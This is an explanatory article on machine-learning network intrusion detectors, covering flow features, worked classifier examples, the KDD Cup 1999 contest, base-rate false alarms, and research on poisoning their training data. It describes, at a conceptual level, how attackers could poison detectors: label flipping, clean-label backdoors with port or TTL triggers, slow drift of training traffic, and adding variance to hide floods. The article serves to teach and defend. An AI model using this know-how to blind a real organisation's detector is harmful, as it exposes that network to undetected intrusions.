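# Machine-learning classifiers in network intrusion detection and the poisoning of their training data

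## How a network intrusion detector learns, and how its training can be attacked

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that inspects traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. In the oldest kind, an expert writes the rules. Another kind uses machine learning to derive its rules from examples of past traffic. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) dates the first such systems to the late 1990s and early 2000s.

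A machine-learning intrusion detector learns from examples, many of which come from people the defender doesn't know. Traffic comes from across the internet, labels may come from a contractor, and entire datasets may come from a public download page. Poisoning means tampering with this material to influence the model. The detector's inputs and the arithmetic of fitting it help explain why poisoning can work and why it is often harder than it sounds.

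### Packets, flows and features

Computers exchange data in packets, small blocks that each carry a header (addresses, port numbers and the protocol in use) and a payload (the content). A NIDS can inspect both, but detection has moved to flow records, partly because encryption now hides much of the payload. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, list privacy rules and traffic volume among the other reasons. A flow is one conversation between two network addresses, made up of packets that share the same two addresses, two ports and transport protocol. Its record, commonly in NetFlow or IPFIX format, summarises it with figures such as duration and the number of packets and bytes. The record of a web visit shows how long it lasted and how much data went each way, but not what was on the page.

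Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, computed features, the inputs to a classifier, from the connection log of Zeek, a widely used monitoring tool. Each line of the log records a connection's addresses and ports, protocol and service, start time, duration, packets and bytes in each direction, and one of 13 codes for how it opened and closed. They grouped connections into 30-second windows for each internal address and destination port, then took the sum, minimum and maximum of packets, bytes and duration. They also counted how many different outside addresses and ports each internal machine had communicated with, since a high count is a typical sign of scanning.

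The result is a table with one row per flow or per window. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Words*, describe classifying such rows as the dominant way to build detectors in practice. They use UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled flows with 39 numeric columns and three categorical ones. Giving every protocol, service and connection state its own column brings the total to about 194 numbers per flow. Researchers call this table the feature space, and they call the real traffic it is computed from the problem space. Unless an attacker can change the table directly, he has to send packets that produce the numbers he wants.

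### Known patterns and departures from normal

A signature is a pattern that corresponds to a known threat. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an email attachment named "freepics.exe". A system that compares traffic with a list of such patterns is simple and very good at catching what is on the list, but if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches.

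An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags traffic that departs from it. It might learn that web traffic takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the network's edge during working hours, and then raise an alert when the share is much larger. The detector can catch attacks that no one has seen before, but it also raises false alarms. A maintenance job that moves large files once a month may well not run during the training period, and the detector will then flag it the first time it runs afterward. Analysts also often struggle to find out why the detector raised an alert.

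The classifiers below train on rows already labeled "attack" or "harmless" and learn whatever separates the two groups. This makes them better than signatures at catching variants of known attacks, but someone has to supply the labels. Many anomaly detectors train without labels, which saves the defender that work but also means an attacker can poison the training data without having to corrupt labels.

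### One connection, three classifiers

Suppose a machine outside the network sends three packets to a server, gets no reply and gives up after a fifth of a second. The same machine has opened 40 connections in the previous 30 seconds. A person would guess that this is a port scan, an attempt to find out which ports are open.

| Feature | Value | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.2 seconds | −0.8 |
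| Packets sent | 3 | −1.2 |
| Bytes returned | 0 | −0.8 |
| Connections from this source in 30 seconds | 40 | 2.0 |

The last column rescales the features so they can be compared, because byte counts run into the thousands while values in seconds are usually smaller. Each scaled value is the raw value minus the training average, divided by the standard deviation. If the average source opens 10 connections and the standard deviation is 15, a source that opens 40 has a scaled value of (40 − 10) / 15 = 2.0.

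A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the raw values. The first test might be whether the source has opened more than 20 connections. It has, so the tree next tests whether fewer than 100 bytes came back. They did, so the tree labels the traffic "attack". A browser loading a page with many parts would also pass the first test, but it would receive plenty of data and be labelled "harmless".

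Fitting the tree means choosing its tests, often by how much they reduce Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. Suppose the training data consists of ten flows, five attacks and five harmless. Their impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, the maximum for two classes. Splitting at 20 connections puts four attacks and one harmless flow on one side, and one attack and four harmless flows on the other, so each side has an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. Splitting on duration leaves three flows of one class and two of the other on each side, which gives an impurity of 0.48. The first test therefore uses the number of connections, and the procedure repeats within each branch. At the end of a branch, the tree predicts the most common class among the training rows there, so enough wrong labels in those rows will reverse the prediction.

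A linear support vector machine (SVM) has no branches. It multiplies each scaled feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. With weights of −0.25, −0.25, −0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −0.5, the connection scores

0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 2.0.

The classifier labels traffic as an attack if its score is above zero and as harmless if it is below. The points that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, and the strip between scores of −1 and +1 is the margin. The margin's width is 2 divided by the length of the weight vector, so smaller weights give a wider margin.

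An SVM should have a wide margin and few training rows inside it or on the wrong side. Write y = +1 for a row with the label "attack" and y = −1 for "harmless". The hinge loss of a row is max(0, 1 − y × score), and fitting means finding the weights that minimise

λ × (squared length of the weights) + (sum of the hinge losses over all training rows),

where λ sets how much a wide margin is worth. The port scan, correctly labelled, has a loss of max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. It is well clear of the margin and has no say in where the boundary goes. Now give the same row the label "harmless". Its loss jumps to 1 + 2 = 3, and the fitting procedure can lower the total by moving the boundary towards it. The pull on each weight is proportional to the row's value for that feature. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving the margin term aside, a single step on this one row takes the weight for "many connections"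 from 0.8 down to 0.6 and the scan's score from 2.0 to about 1.2. Thousands of honest rows would normally pull it back. How many dishonest ones it takes to win is what most of the experiments on poisoning try to measure.

The neural network here has one hidden layer with two neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum like the SVM's, then applies ReLU, which keeps positive results and turns negative ones into zero. The first neuron has weights 0, 0, −1 and 1 and a constant of −0.8, so it responds to many connections with little coming back. Its sum is 0.8 + 2.0 − 0.8 = 2.0. The second, with weights 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, responds to long, heavy transfers. Its sum is −0.4 − 0.6 − 0.8 = −1.8, which ReLU turns into zero. The output neuron combines the two results as 1.5 × 2.0 − 2 × 0 − 1 = 2.0, and the sigmoid function converts that into a probability of attack, 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. A probability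 above a threshold, often 0.5, raises an alert.

Engineers train the network by starting with random weights, then repeatedly measuring the loss on training rows and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce it. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. For the scan, the loss is 0.13 with the right label and 2.13 with the wrong one. The second neuron outputs zero for this row, so it adds nothing to the verdict and its weights do not change when the network trains on the row. A larger network can contain neurons that stay at zero for all ordinary traffic and become active only for one rare combination of values, and nobody would notice them from the network's everyday behaviour. Real networks are large enough for this to happen. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues,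 2026) describes a network trained on flow records, with 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights.

### Counting the errors

Suppose one of these classifiers then judges 1,000 new flows, 100 of which are attacks.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless flows (900) | 18 | 882 |

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 network flows, 100 of which are attacks. It catches 80 of the attacks and wrongly flags 18 harmless flows. Its false negative rate, the share of attacks it misses, is 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless flows it flags, is 2% (18 of 900). Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 82% (80 of 98). Recall, the share of attacks it catches, is 80%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.81. Accuracy is 96.2%, but this is not very informative,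 since a detector that never raised an alert would reach 90%. Precision also falls as attacks become rarer, even when the two error rates stay the same.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the detector alerts at a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, it will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. According to the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, many organisations accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks, although analysts then spend more time checking alerts.

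### Attacks on training and attacks on the finished model

Training a classifier on old traffic makes sense only if new traffic will resemble it. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity. It fails constantly in ordinary networks as users and software change, but an attacker can also shift the traffic in a direction they choose.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks on learning systems, using a NIDS as its running example. A causative attack alters the training process by influencing the training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and looks for weaknesses in the trained detector, for instance by probing it to see what it lets through. Causative attacks are now usually called poisoning, and sending a finished model an input that it will misjudge is usually called evasion. A scanner could evade the decision tree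 above by slowing down to stay under 20 connections, or poison it by getting slow scans into the training data labeled "harmless".

Their scheme also classifies attacks by the damage they do. An integrity attack produces false negatives, so intrusions pass as normal. An availability attack produces so many errors that the detector becomes useless. Poisoning can teach a detector to ignore one known exploit, which is an integrity attack, or to reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off, which is an availability attack and perhaps the easier way to get every exploit through. An exploratory integrity attack finds an intrusion that the detector already misses. Integrity and availability attacks can both be targeted at one exploit or service, or indiscriminate, where the attacker is satisfied with any success.

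The second distinction has shifted slightly since 2006, when availability covered errors of both sorts. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) tied it mainly to false positives, because a filter that blocks harmless traffic is itself denying service. That definition suits a system that blocks traffic, but a NIDS that only raises alerts does its harm more indirectly, by wearing out the people who read them. The word "attack" can also cause confusion. Barreno and colleagues used it only for attempts on the learner and called attempts on the computers behind it "intrusions", but many researchers use "attack" for both.

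How easily a defender can detect poisoning depends on the attacker's goal. According to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025), availability poisoning usually lowers precision, recall and F1 because it degrades the whole model. Integrity poisoning may affect only a handful of flows, and the errors on ordinary test data can look the same as before. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested that defenders keep a special test set of known intrusions and their variants and run it after every training. An unusual number of misses would point to tampering. This is an early form of what is now often called a trusted set, a small body of data whose integrity the defender can vouch for. Barreno and colleagues called the idea speculative, and it works only if the set contains something close to the intrusion the attacker had in mind.

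The attacker's knowledge also matters. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its data, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box for anything in between. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, recommend assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, following the principle from cryptography that a system should not depend on secrets that are unlikely to stay secret. They are more willing to assume that the attacker knows only part of the training data.

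### Three kinds of poisoning

Label flipping is a poisoning attack that gives training examples the wrong class but leaves their feature values unchanged. It takes little skill, but NIST notes that ruining a whole classifier this way may require poisoning a large share of the training examples.

Clean-label poisoning uses correctly labelled examples, so the attacker doesn't need access to the labelling process. The attacker manipulates the content of the examples, for instance by sending harmless traffic with carefully chosen features, which the defender then correctly labels as harmless.

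A backdoor is a learned association that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present. A trigger could be a particular port number that makes the model classify any flow as harmless, whatever its other features.

These can overlap, as when Severi and colleagues planted backdoors with clean labels. NIST regards such backdoors as a more realistic threat than those with false labels, though they typically need more poisoned examples. Backdoors also combine poisoning with evasion, because the attacker must get the trigger into the training data and later add it to the traffic he wants the detector to pass. Reports of such experiments often give the poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that the attacker added or altered, and the attack success rate, which is the share of trigger-carrying attacks that the backdoored model classifies as harmless.

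### Ways into the training data

The most direct way to poison a detector's training data is to send traffic and wait for the defender to train on it. *WAPP* (2026), a paper on web firewalls that learn their policies from live traffic, treats training traffic as something an attacker can reach. In 2007, the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* already listed malicious activity in the learned profile as a common problem of anomaly detectors. An intruder may be active while the detector builds its first profile. Some products also adjust their profiles constantly, because a fixed profile goes stale, and an attacker can then start with small amounts of malicious activity and increase them slowly enough that each new level looks normal. Barreno and colleagues made the same point about every learner that trains continuously, noting that the updates that keep it accurate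 also let an attacker influence it. The attacker's traffic helps him only if the defender retrains on it before the real intrusion.

Attackers can corrupt the labels in training data if they can influence the people or programs that assign them. Høyheim and colleagues mention bribing or infiltrating a company that labels data for others. Attackers could also deceive the labellers, which seems to work better in one direction than the other. Huang and colleagues, writing about spam filters, thought it hard to trick users into marking spam as good mail, but much easier to send them a scrambled message that they would mark as spam. Careful labelling by hand stops most outsiders from corrupting the labels, but it does not prevent clean-label poisoning.

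Good labelled traffic is scarce, so defenders often train on datasets published by others, which attackers can also poison. An attacker can upload a poisoned dataset to a public host such as Zenodo or Kaggle, or put a doctored copy of a well-known dataset on a site that imitates the original. Høyheim and colleagues build their threat model on cases like these. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that the datasets used for deep learning are too large for anyone to check every example. An attacker might also supply a finished model with the backdoor already inside, or tamper with the code that trains it. Severi and colleagues doubted in 2023 that such attacks had much future in security, because companies were growing wary of third-party models. They may be right about models, but a company that trains its own classifier on someone else's data is still exposed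 to poisoning, and labelled traffic is harder to do without than a pre-trained model.

In federated learning, several organisations train one detector together without pooling their traffic. Each participant sends model updates to a central server, so anyone who controls a participant can send false updates without manipulating any traffic.

### Adding data and altering data

Poisoning attacks differ greatly depending on whether the attacker can only add training data or can also change existing data. Huang and colleagues describe two models. In the insertion model, the attacker fully controls a few examples but cannot change the rest, so the natural measure of his effort is the number of examples he needs. In the alteration model, he can change any or all of the examples, but each only to a limited degree, so his effort is measured by the total size of the changes. A spammer who sends messages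 to a filter fits the insertion model, while someone who breaks into the training database could both insert and alter examples.

How inserted traffic changes a NIDS's training data depends on what each row represents. Severi and colleagues assume that the attacker can insert traffic but cannot modify or remove existing traffic. If each row is one flow, a new connection adds a row and leaves the others unchanged. If each row is a 30-second window, the connection may fall in a window that already contains other people's traffic and so change an existing row. It can raise the window's total bytes and its maximum, and it can lower the minimum, but it cannot reduce the total or the number of distinct ports. On features like these, adding traffic can make a quiet machine look busy, but not the reverse.

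Other limits come from the network itself. Links have a maximum capacity, protocols tend to use particular ports, and the number of bytes returned depends partly on the machine at the other end. Høyheim and colleagues therefore rule out direct changes to flow records as unrealistic and alter only features that a sender can set through the packets. They chose time to live, a number in the packet header that limits how many routers the packet may pass through.

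Researchers disagree about which class of training data an outsider can add to. Huang and colleagues assumed in 2011 that an outsider can usually create only malicious examples, and that changes to the harmless class come from insiders. Severi and colleagues assume that an outsider can spread innocuous-looking traffic that ends up in the training set as harmless. The second view seems more plausible for networks, since anyone who can reach a server can also send it ordinary requests, though the defender decides whether those requests enter a training set.

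## Why classifiers took over work from analysts: the DARPA and KDD Cup 1999 experiments

Before classifiers, people looked for intruders by reading audit trails, the records a computer keeps of who logged in, which programs they ran and which files they opened. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) describes how one of the consultancy's customers did it. The customer's mainframes wrote the records for billing. Staff gathered them into one file every day, and every week or month reports went out for review, mostly to people in data processing. The records were more useful for accounting than for security. For example, on some systems they showed how many pages had moved between storage and processor, but not whether anyone had read or written them.

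The consultancy proposed having a program do the first reading, comparing each session with the same user's history and listing the exceptions for a security officer. One test compared two days by squaring the difference in the number of logons for each hour and adding up the squares. Five users scored 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107, so the officer would look into the last two. Another test reported any session in which a measure such as connection time lay more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. If the measure follows a bell curve, that test reports about one innocent session in a hundred, which means many false alarms on a busy machine. The program also can't detect unusual hours for someone who works at all hours.

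Dorothy Denning generalised the idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her model keeps a profile of how each user normally deals with programs and files, and uses statistical tests to check whether new activity fits. Lunt's *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection* (1988) gave the "vast amount of audit data" as the reason for wanting automated tools. Statistics handled the volume, but someone still had to choose what to measure, and the right choice varied from site to site. An intrusion could also consist of steps that each looked normal, making it detectable only from their order.

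The other approach was the expert system, which holds a set of rules written from experts' knowledge and raises an alert when activity matches one of them. Cannady, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Misuse Detection* (1998), called it the most commonly accepted approach of the time and listed its faults. The rules needed frequent updates, which busy administrators might put off, and users still trusted a system that had been neglected. A small variation in an attack could avoid a match. Attacks spread over a long period, or over several attackers, could pass as unrelated events. RealSecure, a commercial monitor that Cannady used, came with more than 360 attack signatures, all written by people.

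### Learning the rules from data

In *Data Mining Approaches for Intrusion Detection*, Lee and Stolfo (1998) wanted to remove as much of this manual work as possible. They gave audit data to RIPPER, a program that learns if-then rules from examples. Their network experiment used packet headers from the gateway between a company's network and the outside world, with one recording of normal traffic and three that contained attacks.

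The classifier trained only on normal connections and learned to guess which service a connection was for, such as web or mail, from its other features. If a connection to the mail port doesn't look like mail, the classifier will guess wrong, so a high rate of wrong guesses suggests an intrusion. The first attempt worked poorly because normal and attack recordings had similar error rates. The rules guessed the wrong service for 4.7% of normal incoming connections and for 6.8% to 13.7% of those in the recordings with attacks.

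Lee and Stolfo then added features that summarised the previous 30 seconds, such as the number of failed connections and the average number of bytes. The rate for normal incoming traffic fell to 0.3%, while the rates for the three attack recordings rose to between 27% and 42%. The classifier had nine rules with 25 conditions in total, few enough for a person to read. For outgoing traffic the gap stayed small, with 0.9% for normal traffic and 2.3% to 3.0% for the attack recordings. These rates are for whole recordings, so they don't measure how many individual intrusions an alarm based on them would catch.

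The improvement came from the features, which people had found by trial and error and which RIPPER then used to write the rules. Lee and Stolfo acknowledged that this preparation took a lot of domain knowledge and might not be easy to automate.

A separate experiment, on the mail program sendmail, tested whether learned rules could catch attacks that nobody had described. The data were sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Rules describing normal sequences detected kinds of intrusion absent from the training data, while rules describing abnormal sequences did well on the kinds in their training data but poorly on others. This supports learning what is normal, provided the training data cover nearly all normal behavior.

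Cannady favoured neural networks, arguing that they could cope with incomplete or distorted data, work fast and recognise attacks that differed from earlier ones. Ghosh and Schwartzbard gave a similar reason in *A Study in Using Neural Networks for Anomaly and Misuse Detection* (1999), complaining that existing systems missed even slight variations of known attacks.

Cannady's own test was small, and he called it a proof of concept, which seems fair. He collected about 10,000 network events, some 3,000 of them simulated attacks from scanning tools, and trained a neural network with nine inputs. Training and testing took 26.13 hours. On 1,000 held-out events, the neural network's outputs had a correlation of 0.976 with the correct answers, and it then found the single attack in each of three further samples. He gave no false positive rate. The inputs included the sender's address, so the neural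 network may partly have learned which machine was running the scanner.

He also saw two drawbacks that matter for poisoning. A neural network depends completely on its training data, and thousands of real attack sequences are hard to obtain because they are sensitive. It is also hard to explain why the network gets an answer right.

### The DARPA simulation and the KDD Cup

The field lacked a large body of labelled traffic on which to compare methods. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for one in 1998. For nine weeks, MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran a network that imitated a typical US Air Force one and attacked it repeatedly, according to the UCI KDD Archive's task description, *Intrusion Detector Learning*. Several research groups tested their detectors on the recorded traffic. Stolfo's group at Columbia University entered rules that RIPPER had learned. *JAM at the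 DARPA IDS Evaluation* (Stolfo, 1998) presented the exercise as a comparison between data mining (learned detectors) and knowledge engineering (hand-built ones).

The following year the recordings became a contest at KDD, a conference on data mining. Stolfo and Lee supplied the data. Seven weeks of traffic made about five million training records and the other two weeks about two million test records, each one a connection with the label "normal" or the name of an attack. The attacks fell into four classes:

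- denial of service, which keeps a machine too busy to serve anyone else
- probing, which looks for machines and weaknesses
- remote-to-local, in which an outsider gains access to a machine where he has no account
- user-to-root, in which an ordinary user gains full control of the machine

Each record had 41 features. Some described the connection itself, including its duration and the number of bytes sent in each direction. Others counted events in the previous two seconds, such as connections to the same machine. A slow scan might probe only once a minute, so other features covered the last 100 connections to a machine, however long those took.

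Connection counts don't help much with remote-to-local and user-to-root attacks. Unlike a flood or a scan, a break-in usually takes just one connection, and the evidence is in the payload. Stolfo and his colleagues used their own knowledge to add features for suspicious content, such as the number of failed logins. The test data contained 14 types of attack absent from the training data, which the organisers thought made the task more realistic.

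*Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) reports on the 24 entries, of which the top three all used decision trees. Pfahringer won with an ensemble that combined bagging and boosting. Bagging trains many models on different random samples of the data and combines their votes. Boosting trains models in sequence and gives more weight to the records that earlier models got wrong. *KDD-99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Levin, 2000) describes the runner-up as a decision forest, and *The MP13 Approach to the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Miheev, Vopilov and Shabalin, 2000) describes the third-place entry, which used voting trees. The differences between the top three were too small to rule out chance.

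The contest penalized some errors more than others. Classifying a remote-to-local attack as normal added 4 penalty points, and classifying a normal connection as a remote-to-local attack added 2. Pfahringer's ensemble therefore chose the class with the lowest expected penalty, which isn't always the most likely one. For example, if the estimated chances were 60% for a normal connection and 40% for a remote-to-local attack, the expected penalty would be 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for answering "normal" and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for answering "remote-to-local", so the ensemble would report the attack. Pfahringer also changed the sampling so that the trees were trained on more examples of the rare, heavily penalized classes.

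Even so, the results varied greatly between classes. The table compares the winner with an entry that used plain nearest neighbour, which gives each new record the label of the most similar training record. The shares are for the 10% samples of the data that Elkan analysed.

| Class | Share of training records | Share of test records | Winner: correctly classified | Nearest neighbour: correctly classified |
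|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.69% | 19.48% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Denial of service | 79.24% | 73.90% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Probing | 0.83% | 1.34% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Remote-to-local | 0.23% | 5.20% | 8.4% | 0.6% |
| User-to-root | 0.01% | 0.07% | 13.2% | 3.5% |

The winning entry classified 14,527 of the 16,189 remote-to-local records, or about 90%, as normal. It still identified 1,360 correctly, against 95 for nearest neighbour, and this difference accounted for most of its overall lead. Only nine of the 24 entries beat nearest neighbour, three of them by margins that could have been due to chance, and the lowest-ranked entry did worse than labelling every connection a probe.

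The best classifiers of 1999 were very good at recognising floods, fairly good at recognising scans and poor at recognising break-ins, which are arguably what an analyst most wants to know about. They did poorly on break-ins partly because remote-to-local attacks were more than 20 times as common in the test data as in the training data. But a defender can't count on next month's attacks having the same proportions as last month's, so this weakness is hard to dismiss as an accident of the contest.

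### Trees, support vector machines and neural networks

The contest results are of little use for comparing the three families, since trees took all the top places and the task rewarded careful handling of the penalties for different errors. Mukkamala, Janoski and Sung directly compared two of the families in *Intrusion Detection Using Neural Networks and Support Vector Machines* (2002). They trained on 7,312 KDD records and tested on another 6,980, classifying each record only as normal or an attack.

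Mukkamala and colleagues' SVM classified 99.50% of records correctly, making about 35 errors. The best of their three neural networks reached 99.25%, with about 52 errors. The SVM trained in 17.77 seconds, while the network took 18 minutes. They thought the faster training would matter when someone discovers a new attack and the detector needs retraining quickly. They also expected SVMs to cope better with large numbers of records and features.

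The one severe disadvantage they saw was that an SVM separates only two classes. It could detect an attack but not identify which of the 22 types in their data it was. Engineers can train several SVMs and combine their outputs to distinguish more classes, but this loses some of the speed. A single neural network can have an output for each class.

This study's accuracy of more than 99% isn't comparable with the contest's weaker results, because its training and test records appear to come from the same pool, with the same types of attack in both. The contest tested classifiers on attacks that were not in the training data. A single accuracy figure also hides errors on rare classes. A detector could miss every user-to-root attack in the contest's test data and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

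Trees have the advantage that people can read them. An analyst can follow the tests that led to an alert, and an administrator can check the rules for any that make no sense. This applies to a single tree or to a rule set as small as Lee and Stolfo's. A voting ensemble is more accurate but loses most of this readability, because reading every tree to understand an alert is impractical.

### A thousand false alarms a day

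None of these accuracy figures says how many of a detector's alerts would be real on an ordinary network. Take one with a million connections a day, 20 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless connections. It will catch about 20 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is

(0.99 × 20) / (0.99 × 20 + 0.001 × 999,980) = 19.8 / 1,019.8 ≈ 2%.

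If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the day's alerts take about 85 hours, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. Catching more attacks would hardly improve precision, which would still be 2% if the detector caught all 20. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or one harmless connection in 50,000. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

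This problem did not show up in the KDD data because about 80% of the records were attacks. The winning entry flagged 331 of 60,593 normal connections as attacks, a false positive rate of 0.55%, and 99.9% of its alerts on the contest's test data were correct. With the same error rates on the network above, it would raise about 5,500 false alarms a day to catch 18 attacks, and only 0.3% of its alerts would be correct. Even 18 is a generous estimate, because the entry owed its high overall detection rate to floods. If all 20 attacks were remote-to-local, it would catch two.

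Attacks are not always as rare as Axelsson assumed, because a single flood or scan can produce thousands of connections. This is how the KDD data came to be mostly attacks. The false-alarm problem is worst for quiet break-ins, which the classifiers were also worst at detecting. Alerts can also be grouped, so that an analyst deals with one suspicious machine instead of 200 suspicious connections.

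Another answer is to put a second detector behind the first. Cannady had suggested something like this in 1998, with a neural network that picks out suspicious events and passes them to an expert system. Suppose the second stage keeps 90% of the real attacks and rejects 99% of the false alarms. The day's alerts then fall to about 18 real and 10 false, a precision of 64%. This works only if the two stages make different mistakes. If both flag the same unusual backup job, the second stage doesn't remove the false alarm.

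### Sommer and Paxson's objection, and the trouble with the data

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so little of the extensive research on anomaly detection with machine learning was in use. They argued that machine learning is poorly suited to the task because it is good at finding activity similar to what it has seen before, whereas an anomaly detector is supposed to find unfamiliar activity, of which its training data may contain no examples.

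They also described several practical difficulties. An intrusion detector's mistakes can do serious harm, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little. Normal traffic varies so much that unusual events happen all the time. A detector can report that a connection is abnormal, but the operator needs to know whether it is dangerous, and an abnormal connection may be harmless. There was also very little good public data for testing detectors.

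Sommer and Paxson's main argument is strongest against detectors that learn only what is normal. They did not object in principle to classifiers that train on labelled attacks and look for similar ones, a task machine learning does well. Such classifiers would be even more useful if most new attacks were variants of old ones, a view the KDD organisers reported. The contest supports this view only weakly, because the entries did poorly on remote-to-local attacks. Lee and Stolfo's sendmail results are some evidence that a detector can find new attacks by learning normal behaviour, at least when that behaviour is as regular as one program's system calls, which are much more regular than a whole network's traffic.

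The complaint about data is harder to answer. Elkan found that only 77,291 of the 311,029 records in the KDD test set were distinct, so about three quarters were repeats. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE says in the *KDD Cup 1999* entry of its dataset catalogue that the data should be used "with reservations, if at all", because of their age and flaws. Its entry on NSL-KDD, a later version that tries to fix the statistical problems, explains that repeats in the training set bias a classifier towards whatever occurs most often. The entry also advises reservations about using NSL-KDD, which is still a simulation of an Air Force network in 1998.

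The KDD Cup contest gave researchers a shared task with published rules, and its test data included attacks that were absent from the training data, a stricter test than many later studies used. The figures are useful for comparing methods on one dataset, but they are poor evidence of how any of the methods would perform on a real network.

### What was left for the analysts

Classifiers took over the sorting of connection records from human analysts because a classifier can read a million records a day and a person can't. Nobody seriously proposed going back, but the people who built these systems still expected a person to handle the output. The 1980 proposal was for a set of tools for security officers. Cannady's stand-alone design would forward suspicious events to an administrator or to an automated response system. Mukkamala and colleagues wrote that an intrusion detection system mainly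 alerts administrators and doesn't usually act against an intrusion. Lee and Stolfo wanted better tools to help staff understand the anomalies that their classifiers found.

Much of the analysts' knowledge also moved to an earlier stage. Someone who would once have written a rule about failed logins now made the number of failed logins a feature and let the learning program set the threshold. Someone also had to label the examples, and people make mistakes. The KDD test set was released with faulty labels, though the training labels were unaffected. Several contestants noticed the errors, and the organisers corrected them before announcing the results. These were honest errors in a dataset that experts had built for the purpose, and they were found because 24 competing teams were studying it closely, a level of attention that few companies' training data gets.

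The basic design has lasted, and its appeal is much the same as in 1998, since retraining a classifier is quicker than writing rules by hand. The architecture Lee and Stolfo proposed already had learning programs that would continuously compute new models and pass them to the detectors. This spares analysts from updating the rules, but the detector then keeps learning from traffic that no analyst has read.

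## Poisoning a backbone traffic monitor: the Abilene experiments of 2008 and 2009

An anomaly detector that trains on unlabelled traffic is probably the easiest kind for an outsider to poison, because he only has to send traffic. In 2008 a group from the University of California, Berkeley, and Intel Research measured how much he would have to send. They tested a detector for backbones, the long-distance networks that carry traffic between cities, on data from Abilene, which connected American universities. The detector measures the total traffic on each link, rather than individual connections, to find sudden surges, such as a denial-of-service flood crossing the network on its way to a victim.

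### From link volumes to a residual

The detector comes from a 2004 paper by Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*. Customers' traffic enters and leaves a backbone at sites called points of presence. Network engineers call all the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another an origin-destination flow. It combines many ordinary flows, so this section calls it a path to avoid confusion. A surge on one path adds traffic to every link it crosses, but those links also carry traffic from other paths, which can be much larger. Measuring every path separately cost more than many operators would pay. Routers already reported the total volume on each link, so Lakhina and colleagues set out to find surges on paths from link totals alone.

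Lakhina and colleagues put the traffic totals in a matrix with one row per time interval and one column per link. A week of ten-minute intervals on Abilene gave 1,008 rows and 41 columns. They subtracted each column's average and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. Each direction is a weighted mixture of links. Three or four directions captured most of the variance, although the networks had more than 40 links, because traffic nearly everywhere rises by day and falls at night. The researchers kept four directions and called the space they span the normal subspace.

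Write x for a new row of measurements, less the averages, and v₁ to v₄ for the four directions, each of length 1. The detector splits x into two parts:

modelled traffic = (x·v₁)v₁ + (x·v₂)v₂ + (x·v₃)v₃ + (x·v₄)v₄

residual = x − modelled traffic

Here x·v is the amount of x that lies in direction v. The detector raises an alert when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how much the training traffic varied in the directions left out. At the strictest setting that Lakhina and colleagues used, one harmless interval in 1,000 should exceed it if the traffic follows a bell curve.

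They tested this by adding large artificial surges to every path at every point in a day. The detector caught 90% of them on Abilene and 93% on the European backbone of Sprint, a commercial operator. It did worse on paths whose traffic varied a lot, because the normal subspace tends to line up with those paths and absorb part of the surge. An attacker who could make traffic on a quiet path vary a lot would therefore make surges on that path harder to detect.

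### How extra variance hides a flood

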